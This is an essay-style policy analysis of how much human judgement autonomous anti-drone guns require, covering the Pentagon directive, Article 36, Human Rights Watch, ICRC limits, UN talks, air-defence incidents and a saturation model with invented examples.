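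In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official also described the policy as stricter than it is, claiming that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". "In the loop" usually means that a person approves each engagement, but the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon includes systems that engage targets without that approval. The same official placed responsibility with "the human operator and the chain of command". That is closer to the text, but the argument for advance permission depends on a particular person being responsible, not a whole chain of command.

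Practice may fall short of policy as well. The Pentagon requires artificial intelligence in weapons to follow its ethical principles and its responsible-AI strategy. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that four said their project's requirements did not align with the responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, some were at an early stage, and it is unclear whether any was an air defence gun. But a commander who sets limits for a machine relies on somebody to notice if it stops keeping to them.

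### The revision ordered in June 2026

According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum issued on 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive. Unless an unpublished revision exists, the exemption for supervised defence is unchanged.

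On 28 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a separate memorandum on counter-drone equipment, which is easy to mistake for the update. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, it requires officials to finish legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the information they need. It also bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk, and requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. The department said that the memorandum does not change the rules on operational use, so a base might get its automatic guns sooner but would have no wider permission to fire them.

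The content of the update is therefore still disputed. CSIS wants the definition to cover all the software and sensors that lead to a strike, not just the weapon. Just Security asks for a clearer statement of how narrow a "specific target group" must be. This matters for drone defence because, under a looser definition, "the drones now approaching from the north" could count as a group that an operator had selected, and the guns firing on them could count as semi-autonomous weapons. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that he feared the Pentagon would move too fast. Horowitz was less worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress should write the central role of people into law.

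### Facts that arise after the order

The most serious objection to this view is that the situation can change after the commander has made a judgement and issued the order. Just Security describes an attack in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks in the same area, or whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible if they do so unlawfully.

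A weapons-free zone avoids part of this problem because its limits are a place and a class of target, so the permission still covers attackers who scatter. But the facts that made the limits reasonable can change. Suppose that at 00:30 families leave the village and walk along the road west of the base. The no-fire sector covers the village, to the south, but not the road, which nobody considered when writing the order. The guns are still free to fire over the road, and bullets and wreckage may fall on it.

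Defenders reply that a well-written permission includes ways to correct mistakes. The supervisor may see the families on a camera and stop the guns. The police may telephone the base, and the duty officer can add the western road to the no-fire sector without asking anyone. If nobody notices, the permission runs out at 04:00, which does nothing for the families at 00:30 but keeps the commander's mistake from lasting until morning. A shorter permission gives better protection but needs more renewals, which jamming could block. Whether a supervisor can step in within seconds is an empirical question.

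They can also point out that every use of force relies on information that is a little out of date. An operator approving the shot at 23:40 from a radar screen would not see the road either. A later decision is better only if the person making it knows more, and an operator with half a minute at night may know less than the officer did at noon. This is a good argument against assuming that the last moment is always the best time to decide. But far more can change in six hours than in thirty seconds, and someone looking at the scene would notice some of those changes, such as people on a road.

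Responsibility is harder to settle. Under Devitt's conditions, people are not morally responsible for outcomes they could not have foreseen. An officer who could not have foreseen the families on the road would seem to escape blame if falling bullets hit them, and nobody can blame the guns. A defender of the view could reply that the officer could have foreseen, more generally, that six hours next to a village would probably bring an event nobody had planned for. The officer would then be responsible for how long the permission lasted and for whether anyone was watching the road.

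## The view that people must judge each attack

Critics of advance permission cite the families on the road at 00:30 as the reason an order written at noon is not enough. They hold that a person must judge each attack, and that drawing a zone or setting a status only prepares for that judgement.

### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 (2016), a British campaign group, set out this argument in a paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The group coined the term "meaningful human control" in 2013, and its full demand is for such control over individual attacks.

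The group Article 36 starts from two premises. The first is that most people would find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a fire button in response to a computer's prompt, without understanding what is happening, does not have control in any real sense. An officer who approves each shot because of a computer's label would therefore fail the group's test.

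Under that test, the weapon must be predictable, reliable and understandable to its users. Those who plan the attack need to know what they want to achieve and avoid, which objects the weapon will treat as targets, and what else is in the area, including civilians. They must make their judgement while this information is still accurate, and may need a way to intervene if the weapon operates for long. Commanders and the people who build and maintain the weapon must answer for the result.

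Information goes out of date, so the size of the area and the length of the permission matter. Article 36 argues that, for places of equal complexity, a larger area or a longer period always means less control, because people come and go and the commander's aims may change. It accepts that a large stretch of sea may be easier to understand than a small piece of land. Article 36 gives no figure that would rule out the supply base's circle, which covers about three square miles for six hours and has a village and a road nearby.

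Article 36 is stricter about how many attacks one decision can cover. It accepts that an attack may include several strikes on several objects, as long as it has some boundary in space, time and purpose, but it says a machine may not move from one attack to the next without a new human judgement. Otherwise, it fears, armies with autonomous weapons will stretch the word "attack" until one approval covers a whole operation, including actions that would be illegal if judged separately. National reviews of new weapons would not catch this, because the reviewers would use the stretched meaning too.

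Some critics go further, including the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who wants people "to deliberate about a target before initiating any and every attack". If each drone is a separate target, that comes close to requiring a person to approve each one, with time to think first.

### Whether the campaigners accept a defensive exception

Human Rights Watch helped to found Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The campaign has more than 270 member organisations in 70 countries, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Despite its name, it does not want to ban every weapon that selects its own targets.

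Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch drafted *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2020), the campaign's answers to common questions about its proposal. The treaty would cover all weapons that use sensors to select and engage targets, including the supply base's automatic guns. It would ban weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, such as machine-learning systems too complex for their users to understand. It would also ban weapons that select people as targets, even under human control. Other weapons would be legal, subject to duties to keep them under control, which might include limits on where and for how long they operate. Stop Killer Robots' *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021), a guide for policymakers, kept this combination of bans and duties.

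Docherty writes that two air defence systems, Israel's rocket-intercepting Iron Dome and the American Phalanx gun, seem to be under meaningful human control. They work within tight settings in fairly controlled surroundings, they fire at munitions rather than people, and a person can override them. The treaty would therefore be "unlikely to restrict their use". Human Rights Watch's page *Killer Robots* similarly notes that some autonomous weapons have existed for years, but with limits on their type, duration, area and environment.

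Docherty accepts the two systems because of how they operate, not because they are defensive, and would still ban a purely defensive gun that selected people as targets. The supply base has several of the same features, since its guns fire at small drones within a fixed zone while a supervisor watches. But its surroundings are more crowded than the open sea around a warship, and "drones" is a looser class than incoming rockets. Docherty also rules out control that consists only of switching a weapon on. If the guns recognised drones with a machine-learning camera, states would have to decide whether the crew understood the system well enough to keep it out of the banned category.

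Neither campaigners nor states have settled how direct human control must be in every case. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), governments at the UN talks in 2025 were discussing "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and were asked, among other things, whether direct control is necessary. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), published in June, still describes the problem as the removal of meaningful human control from decisions to use force.

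Campaigners also have a moral reason for wanting a person to decide. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), argues that people should make the decision because they can apply broad principles and past experience to a particular situation. The argument rests on respect for human life, so it is weaker when the target is a drone with no one aboard, but it still applies in full to the people below.

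### One attack or 200

The main relevant treaty is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. Most states have joined it. The United States has not, but it accepts many of the same rules. The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence", so shooting down an enemy drone counts as an attack.

Three duties apply to an attack. Distinction means aiming only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution means taking feasible steps to spare civilians, including checking the target and calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Article 36 points out that the protocol places the duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who must be people, and that a target must offer a military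 advantage in the circumstances at the time.

Suppose 200 drones reach the supply base within ten minutes. The number of judgements the defenders must make depends on whether their fire counts as one attack or 200.

If the defence against a drone raid counts as a single attack, one careful decision can cover it. The drones come from one enemy, at one time, towards one place, and the defenders have one purpose. Soldiers do not make a legal decision for every bullet in a firefight. An officer who sees the raid on radar, checks the road and the village, and then allows the guns to fire has judged the attack. To judge proportionality, the officer compares the harm expected from all the falling bullets and wreckage with the value of saving the base.

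If there are 200 attacks, it is because the guns aim at 200 objects, which may differ. One could be a journalist's drone that has strayed into the raid, and flying among attacking drones does not make it a military target. The danger to people on the ground may also vary, since bullets fired at the twelfth drone may land on an empty hill and those fired at the 150th may land on families. An officer who weighs only the total might accept the shot at the 150th drone without noticing it, because a few casualties can look small beside the loss of a base. The officer might refuse the same shot if judging it separately. But making 200 decisions in ten minutes leaves three seconds for each, and one person might not be able to keep up that pace.

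The treaty does not specify which reading is right, and Article 36 concedes that the law alone cannot answer the question. In its example, a single decision to attack a group of armoured vehicles may be reasonable if they are close together in an area the commander knows. As the vehicles spread out, the commander knows less about each place, and at some point one judgement no longer covers them all. By that standard, a dense raid from the north looks like one attack, while drones that arrive singly from every direction through the night look like many attacks.

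The timing of the decision matters more than the number of attacks. Even if the 200 drones are one attack, the officer who gave the order at noon did not know that it was coming or who would be on the road. Defenders of advance permission reply that the order was itself the decision, but Article 36's rule points to something between a six-hour permission and approval of every shot. The duty officer would release the guns when a raid appeared and return them to manual control when it ended, so a raid at 03:00 would need a new decision. Supervised automatic guns could work this way if the radar gave a minute's warning, but the supply base's order does not require this.

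The legal judgement is also easier for most drones than for most other targets. An enemy attack drone is a lawful target and has nobody aboard. Shooting down a friendly scout drone does not breach any of the three duties, because they protect civilians. The hard cases are civilian aircraft and people on the ground. Weapons free is poorly suited to civilian aircraft because it permits fire on anything not positively identified as friendly, while the protocol requires defenders to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian. An order could narrow that gap by closing the airspace and publicising the closure, but a civilian pilot who never heard the warning would still be at risk.

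### The free-fire zone objection

The Vietnam War offers a well-known warning against letting a zone's boundary replace judgement about each target. American and South Vietnamese commanders marked out free-fire zones, where artillery and aircraft could fire without the usual clearance from local officials. The authorities told civilians to leave or moved them out, but many stayed or came back. Civilians in the zones formally kept their legal protection, but critics charged that soldiers in practice treated anyone they found there as an enemy.

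The objection is that a commander who permits attacks within a zone does not change who is inside it. A farmer who returned to his field in a free-fire zone was still a civilian. Additional Protocol I later banned the related practice of bombarding several separate military targets in a populated area as if they were one.

Less of this applies to a small volume of closed airspace, because people don't live or farm at 600 feet. A drone over a military base at night is there because somebody sent it or lost control of it, so its presence is much better evidence of hostility than a farmer's presence in his field. If the defenders are wrong, they usually destroy a machine rather than kill a person.

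The objection is stronger against larger zones, because airspace that a commander regards as empty may contain airliners or medical helicopters. It applies almost unchanged to the ground, because closing the airspace over the western road does not clear the road itself. Weapons tight does not avoid the problem either if crews may treat any aircraft that breaks the airspace plan as hostile.

### Bode and Watts on air defence crews

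Docherty's acceptance of Iron Dome and Phalanx assumes that the person who has the power to override them is able to use it. The international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts questioned this assumption in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021). They catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems, which at least sixty states in total had operated, and then examined five occasions when air defence crews destroyed the wrong aircraft.

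| Aircraft | Weapon | Deaths | What Bode and Watts report about the crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air Flight 655, July 1988 | Aegis, on USS Vincennes | 290 | It had four minutes between first radar contact and the decision to fire, and wrongly believed that the airliner was descending. |
| A British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F-18, March and April 2003 | Patriot | 3 | The system took the Tornado for a missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide. |
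| Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, July 2014 | Buk | 298 | It was probably operating without its usual radar and command vehicles. |
| Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, January 2020 | Tor-M1 | 176 | It could not reach its superiors for permission and had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. |

From these cases and the catalogue, Bode and Watts conclude that automation has turned operators from controllers into monitors. They call the remaining job minimal and yet "impossibly complex". Normally the operators have little to do, so their attention and skill decline. But on the rare occasions when the machine is wrong, they must notice within seconds and understand it well enough to overrule it. Several short-range systems in the catalogue can reportedly fire about six seconds after detecting a target.

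The Patriot crews show the problem most clearly. The U.S. Army had taught them to trust the system and had cut their training and the experience it expected of them. The Army knew that the software sometimes misidentified aircraft but did not make this clear to the operators. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the 2003 campaign were against friendly jets.

Bode and Watts argue that decades of such practice have quietly led states to see a reduced human role as normal. They want a treaty to require that operators understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, know enough about the situation, and can question the system's choice as well as stop it. They support the campaign's treaty but think the campaign accepts existing air defences too easily. They think limits on target, place and time are not enough if the operator cannot make a real decision when the weapon fires.

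The study has weaknesses as evidence about drone zones. Its catalogue relies on public material, including press reports and manufacturers' marketing, which may exaggerate or play down automation. The rules of engagement are mostly secret, so Bode and Watts could not establish how often crews use the automatic modes, and they describe the entries as indicative. They chose five incidents that were prominent failures, so the cases show how control can break down but not how often it does, and they leave out any deaths that slower decisions might have caused. All five targets were crewed aircraft, and none of the weapons was defending against small drones.

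Some of the cases also count against relying on a person at the last moment. The Vincennes crew misread a display that correctly showed the airliner climbing, while the captain of another American ship with the same radar data did not fire. Bode and Watts think the crew in Tehran was probably operating manually, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the automatic settings should not have confused the two. A machine operating within its limits might not have fired where frightened people did. The five incidents are better evidence for giving crews training, time and outside information than for requiring a person to judge each attack.

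### The cost to the defenders

The main reply to this view is that people under attack can die while someone decides whether to fire. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 American sailors. The ship had watched the jet for an hour, and its captain had decided not to engage. The United States then gave its captains more freedom to fire. The Vincennes destroyed the Iranian airliner under those looser rules, fourteen months after the attack on the Stark.

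After the 2003 shootings, Patriot crews needed permission from an air force authority before each engagement. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, wrote that this "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for crews to ask first.

Neither example shows that a person at the weapon is always too slow. The Stark's captain had plenty of time but judged wrongly. The Patriot rule sent the decision to a distant headquarters, and a trained officer beside the launcher could have decided sooner. A drone that comes over a hill a mile away and reaches the base in 31 seconds better supports the defenders' side, especially if twenty more follow it.

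The defenders' side adds that approval under such pressure is not worth much. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote an American delegation to the UN talks, which argued that an operator "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve a weapon's recommendations exercises little judgement, if any. Article 36 says much the same about the fire button but draws a different conclusion. The American delegation held that people can also exercise judgement through automation, by deciding in advance what the machine will do. Article 36 wants to keep each attack small and short enough for a person to assess.

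Requiring only one decision per raid removes much of the disadvantage to the defenders, because an officer decides once, as the raid comes into view, and the guns then fire at full speed. The disadvantage remains when nobody sees the attack coming. Better radar would make such attacks rarer, and jamming and shelters would save some lives when they happen, but a critic who insists on a human judgement every time has to accept that some bases will suffer hits that guns already in automatic mode could have prevented.

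Firing without a person judging each attack moves part of the danger onto people outside the base, who did not choose to live beside it. Proportionality allows the defenders to fire over an occupied road if the harm they expect is not excessive compared with what they are protecting, but somebody has to know that the road is occupied to make that comparison.

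## The view that advance permission is acceptable only against narrow targets, places and times

People who hold the middle position in this debate accept that a person can authorise fire before a target appears, but only if the target, place and time are so limited that whatever the person checked beforehand will still be true when the weapon fires. For example, a commander can avoid much of the risk to passers-by by allowing automatic fire only where there is no road for anyone to walk along.

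If only attack drones can set off the gun and nobody is underneath, every shot would be lawful. The officer therefore doesn't need to know which drone will come or when, and nobody has to judge 200 drones in ten minutes.

### The Red Cross limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published the best-known version of this position in May 2021. It wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects cannot be "sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". Every other autonomous weapon, including an automatic gun that shoots at drones, would be legal within limits. The limits would cover the type of target, how long the weapon operates, over what area and on what scale, whether civilians are present, and whether a person can supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

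The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the reasoning for these limits. The person who switches on an autonomous weapon does not know what will trigger it, or exactly when or where. They must therefore ensure that every strike it could make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is on, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. Nobody can do this if almost anything might happen, so the limits narrow the range of possible events.

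The ICRC would allow only targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships, radars and enemy weapons. Other objects are military only because of how people are using them at the time. A civilian lorry becomes a lawful target while it carries soldiers to the front, but a sensor that recognises the lorry's shape would also pick out the same model carrying refugees. By this reasoning a Shahed attack drone is an easy case, since it has no civilian use. A shop-bought quadcopter with a grenade strapped underneath is closer to the lorry, because the same model also has civilian uses.

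The ICRC, much like Article 36, wants limits on time and area because the facts may change after the decision. A lawful shot can become unlawful moments later if civilians enter the area. In its later paper, the ICRC specifies that limits on scale include the number of engagements. If effective supervision is not feasible, it wants the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself.

The ICRC counts each engagement of a separate object as an attack, but holds that all the attacks begin when a person activates the weapon. The officer defending the supply base against 200 drones would then be launching 200 attacks with one decision, which is permissible only if the decision is sound for all of them. The ICRC acknowledges that others define an attack differently. It also allows a commander to consider the military benefit of related strikes together when they form one operation with a clear beginning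 and end. The shots at a single raid could therefore count together towards saving the base, while a shot at an unconnected drone four hours later would need its own justification.

The ICRC does not regard instructions given in advance as a sufficient precaution by themselves, because the duty to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful continues after the order. It also does not accept a weapon's speed as an excuse. If defenders could feasibly use a slower weapon that lets a person step in and spare civilians, the law may require them to use it, though a base with 31 seconds to act may have no such weapon.

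Armed forces already follow most of these limits. According to the ICRC, they typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent or kept out, and almost always under human supervision. It names landmines as the main exception.

### Lighter control for defence against incoming objects

The ICRC's limits are the same whatever the weapon's task. Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, proposed in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021) that the degree of human control should vary with the weapon's task and surroundings.

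They build on a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, which runs from the most human control to the least:

1. A person studies and chooses the target.
2. A computer lists possible targets, and a person chooses among them.
3. A computer chooses the target, and a person must approve it.
4. A computer chooses the target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A computer chooses the target and attacks with nobody involved.

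Amoroso and Tamburrini would require strict human control by default. States could then agree on exceptions, written as if-then rules that set the required level of control according to what a weapon does, what it attacks and where. The lightest requirement would apply to defence against incoming objects, where a weapon could fire automatically while a person watches and can veto an attack.

They base this view on three purposes of human control. A person can catch the weapon's mistakes before they harm civilians, a person can be held responsible, and decisions about people's lives stay with beings who can make moral judgements. The case for strict control is weaker against an incoming missile or attack drone, because the defenders can often recognise it by its speed and course, which leaves fewer mistakes to catch, and because nobody is aboard. The short time available to respond weakens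 it further. Responsibility matters just as much, so an officer still has to switch the system on and someone has to watch it.

Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct from indirect control. Under direct control, the machine depends on a person, who might, for example, be able to override it. Indirect control is the trust that people can place in the machine's performance. Amoroso and Tamburrini would let a ship's crew rely more on indirect control because the ship's gun has a simple job.

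What the exception covers depends on the word "incoming". A Shahed diving at the supply base is clearly incoming, while a quadcopter circling half a mile away and filming the gun positions is not. The base's order treats them alike, but a strict reading of the exception would cover only the Shahed, and somebody would have to approve the shot at the quadcopter. This is less of a handicap for the defenders than it might seem, because they usually have time to ask when a drone is only watching.

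### What the UN talks have agreed

Governments discuss these limits under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty restricting weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a few governments can hold up the rest. Between 2024 and 2026, a group of government experts met for 30 days to draft elements of a possible agreement, without settling whether it would be binding. The group's December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), described an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. That wording did not require the target to be a person, so it would cover automatic guns that shoot at drones.

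The experts agreed on a non-binding final text overnight on 4 to 5 September 2026. An automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarising the text for a preparatory meeting that month. The text confirms that the law of war applies to these weapons, calls for human control and judgement and specifies how people exercise them. It also lists measures to reduce risk, based on a requirement that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

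Some governments had weakened the text in the last hours. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes that removed references to ethics, to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported that the United States also wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgement. Removing "predictability" matters for a gun that uses machine learning to recognise drones, because the ICRC would ban such a gun if its users could not predict what it would shoot at. The requirement to understand the weapon's expected effects partly serves the same purpose.

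For that final session, the ICRC (2026) had asked in a working paper for the draft to include a ban on weapons that target people and the restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature. The restriction on targets would do most to narrow a permission to shoot down drones.

The convention's review conference, held every five years, then met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The conference instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and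 said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to a UN General Assembly committee resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations.

The convention is therefore unlikely to produce binding limits before late 2028, if it produces any. The existing law of war applies in the meantime. The ICRC thinks a rigorous reading of that law already leads to many of the limits it proposes, but acknowledges that states disagree.

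### A checklist and three cases

Commanders can use the limits without waiting for a treaty. The five limits of an order show what it permits, and the questions below test whether that permission is narrow enough. The first question comes from Amoroso and Tamburrini, and the rest adapt the ICRC's recommendations. All three cases are invented.

A frigate is 60 miles from land when its radar detects ten attack drones approaching. The captain puts a short-range gun into automatic mode for 15 minutes. The nearest other vessel is 12 miles away.

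A platoon holds a stretch of trench in an area that civilians left months ago. It has an automatic machine gun with a camera that recognises small drones. Both armies fly the same models of commercial quadcopter, and friendly ones pass overhead all day. The platoon's commander wants to leave the gun in automatic mode around the clock.

An air base lies half a mile from blocks of flats and a hospital with a helicopter pad. After several raids by attack drones, the base commander wants automatic guns to operate every night from dusk to dawn.

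| Question | Ship at sea | Front-line trench | Air base beside a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the gun fire only at incoming objects? | Yes | No, it also fires at drones that are hovering or leaving | Yes, if its settings include heading |
| Is everything that could trigger it military by nature? | Very probably, this far out | Doubtful, because the quadcopters are civilian models | No, hobby and police drones could fit the settings |
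| Will the facts stay the same while it is on? | Yes, for 15 minutes | No, friendly flights change all day | No, traffic changes all night |
| Does the commander know what is in the whole area that the fire can reach? | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Is there a limit on engagements? | In effect, the ten drones on radar | No | No |
| Are civilians and civilian objects absent? | Yes | Probably | No |
| Can someone supervise the gun and stop it in time? | Yes, if an operator stays at the console | Doubtful, if the crew is sheltering from shellfire | Perhaps, with a direct line to the hospital and police |

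The captain can switch the gun on, but the ship's own helicopter has to stay on deck while a gun like Phalanx is in automatic mode. The answers would change if the frigate entered a busy strait, where a ferry might be within range of the bullets and a fishing boat could sail out from behind an island within 15 minutes.

Applying the checklist at the trench shows a gap in the ICRC's limits, which protect civilians and people who are out of the fight but not friendly drones. If the platoon used military drones that only the two armies fly, the target question would be easy to answer, but the gun could still destroy its own side's scout drones all day without breaching any of the limits. Its commander has to add a rule to protect them. For example, the gun could fire automatically for ten minutes at a time while the platoon's pilots keep their drones on the ground.

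Small drones also fly low, so the gun may fire almost horizontally, towards friendly soldiers in the next trench or wounded men lying in the open. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would rule out a camera that also reacted to them, but bullets aimed at a drone could still hit them. A minimum angle of elevation would help, but it would let the lowest drones through.

The air base does not meet the ICRC's condition on civilians, and no time limit can fix that because the flats are always there. The base could divide its airspace so that the guns fire automatically only on the side away from the city, over empty land that the base has fenced off. On the city side, an officer would approve each shot or the base would rely on jamming. This meets the ICRC's limits if the bullets and wreckage come down inside the fence. But an attacker who notices the arrangement will send the drones in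 over the flats.

### How long, how large, how many shots

In 2021 the ICRC said the purpose of its limits was to allow human judgement and control "in relation to a specific attack", but it gives no figure for any of them. A fifteen-minute permission can therefore be acceptable at sea and too long beside a hospital. This is sensible, but it also allows a commander who wants a six-hour permission to argue that six hours is short enough.

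A commander might use a rough calculation to choose how long the permission lasts. Suppose that at night a group of people walks along the road beside the supply base about once every two hours, at random times. If the road is empty when the guns go into automatic, the chance that it stays empty for *t* hours is *e* to the power of −0.5*t*, which is about 5% for the six hours in the order and about 92% for ten minutes. Watching twice as much road, with the same number of walkers per mile, has the same effect as doubling the time, so a commander who needs a larger zone can compensate with a shorter permission. The formula assumes that people appear at a steady rate. An air raid may send many of them out at once, and the real chance for ten minutes would then be lower than 92%.

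Limits on the number of shots are harder to set. Treaties sometimes contain numerical limits. The ICRC notes, for example, that the Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons only if they carry fewer than ten submunitions, each designed to detect and engage a single object. But if a base's guns had to stop after ten engagements, the eleventh drone would get through. A count works better as a reminder for a supervisor to check the situation again. In a raid of 200 drones in ten minutes, a supervisor who had to reconfirm the permission after every 20 engagements would do so about once a minute. That might be often enough to notice that the raid had ended or that the guns had started firing in a new direction.

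### Objections from both sides

Soldiers can object that the limits forbid automatic defence in the places that need it most. Attack drones are often aimed at cities and power stations, where civilians are always present and the guns endanger the same people they protect. A wrecked drone that falls in a street may do less harm than one that reaches a block of flats. The existing rule on proportionality lets a commander weigh those harms, while the ICRC's limit on civilian presence would forbid automatic defence there whatever the balance. The American exemption for supervised defence of staffed bases against saturation attacks does not require that civilians be absent.

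Supporters of the limits can reply that the restriction applies only to automatic fire, so defenders of a city could still jam drones or approve each shot. That is a good answer for a few drones but may not be for a mass attack. The ICRC's strict wording is hard to defend if the only alternative to automatic fire is letting the drones hit the city. A commander would at least need to show that falling bullets and wreckage were likely to hurt fewer people than the drones.

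Russia opposes any new limits. Its delegate told the September meeting that existing law already applies in full, that he saw no convincing argument for more restrictions, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. But governments that accept existing law draw different limits from it. If one air force thinks the law permits six hours of automatic fire beside a village and another thinks it permits ten minutes, a common rule would add to the law by setting one limit for both.

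Critics on the other side can object that the ICRC's condition on supervision is too weak. The ICRC asks for supervision only "to the maximum extent feasible", so a government could argue that effective supervision is infeasible for a gun that fires within seconds, which is where Bode and Watts found human control weakest. The ICRC has partly answered this by refusing to accept speed as an excuse when a slower weapon would work. Where nothing slower would work, the ICRC's remaining safeguard is a shutdown mechanism, which limits how long a mistake can last but does not prevent it.

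Critics of advance permission could also argue from the history of landmines that limits on automatic guns will fail. States first tried to make landmines acceptable with fences, monitoring and limits on how long they stayed active. Those rules proved inadequate, and in 1997 most states banned mines designed to be set off by a person.

But the comparison with mines also supports the middle position. States banned mines that people set off but left anti-vehicle mines legal under restrictions, which is roughly the line the ICRC wants to draw between weapons that target people and those that target objects. A mine can also lie unwatched in a field for decades, whereas a frigate's crew can turn off its gun after 15 minutes. A gun left in automatic mode for months beside a village is much more like the mine.

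## Whether operators can approve drones one at a time in a mass attack

Advance permission to fire saves more of a base only when people approve shots more slowly than the weapons can take them. Much of the case for automatic fire rests on the argument that nobody could approve every shot if 200 drones arrived in ten minutes, so commanders have to give permission in advance. But guns also need time to turn, aim and fire, and permission to shoot at a second drone doesn't help while a gun is still firing at the first.

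### A formula for saturation

Saturation is an attack with more drones than the defence can handle in the time available. If a person approves each target, the number of drones stopped is the smallest of three numbers:

*D* = min(*N*, *A*, *K*)

*N* is the number of drones that arrive, *A* is the number the operators can approve in the time available, and *K* is the number the weapons can destroy in that time. Under weapons free, *A* is no longer a limit, and the defence stops *N* or *K* drones, whichever is smaller.

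Suppose that 20 drones come at once, that they are within reach of three guns for 80 seconds, and that every shot hits. These figures are invented. An operator who needs 10 seconds to approve each target can approve eight in that time. Each gun needs 16 seconds per kill, so the three together can destroy 15 drones. The base therefore stops eight drones with one operator approving each target, and 15 under weapons free.

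A second operator raises the number of approvals to 16, more than the guns can use, so the base again stops 15 drones, now with a person approving every shot. With only one gun, the base stops five drones whatever the form of permission.

| Defence | Approvals possible | Kills possible | Stopped under weapons free | Stopped with per-target approval | The same, if approval starts only when the drones are in range |
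|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operator, three guns | 8 | 15 | 15 | 8 | 6 |
| Two operators, three guns | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 11 |
| One operator, one gun | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The last column corrects a flaw in the formula, which counts an approval in the 80th second even though no gun has time left to act on it. The guns also stand idle until the first approvals arrive. To reach the formula's figures in this example, the operators have to begin 20 seconds before the drones come into range. With two operators, starting that early adds four drones to the total.

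How much warning operators get depends on the drone. Taran, Kotlyarenko and colleagues (2023) write in *Combined Arms Units to Combat Iranian-Made Strike UAVs*, guidelines for Ukrainian ground units, that radar can detect a Shahed from more than 50 kilometres away and that people can hear one from more than 20 kilometres away in quiet weather. At 150 kilometres an hour, a Shahed takes 20 minutes to fly 50 kilometres and eight minutes to fly 20. In eight minutes, one operator could approve 48 targets at 10 seconds each. But Russian crews also route Shaheds along rivers and main roads, as low as 20 metres, to hide the engine noise. A small quadcopter that rises from behind a hill gives almost no warning.

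Advance permission is less valuable when guns miss, as real guns do. If half of the engagements in the example failed, three guns would make 15 attempts and destroy 7.5 drones on average under weapons free. With one operator giving eight approvals, they would destroy about seven, if each approval lasted until the drone was down. The gain from advance permission would shrink from seven drones to about half a drone. Advance permission is more valuable at a base with quick, accurate guns or dozens of interceptor drones ready to launch, which could destroy targets much faster than one person could approve them.

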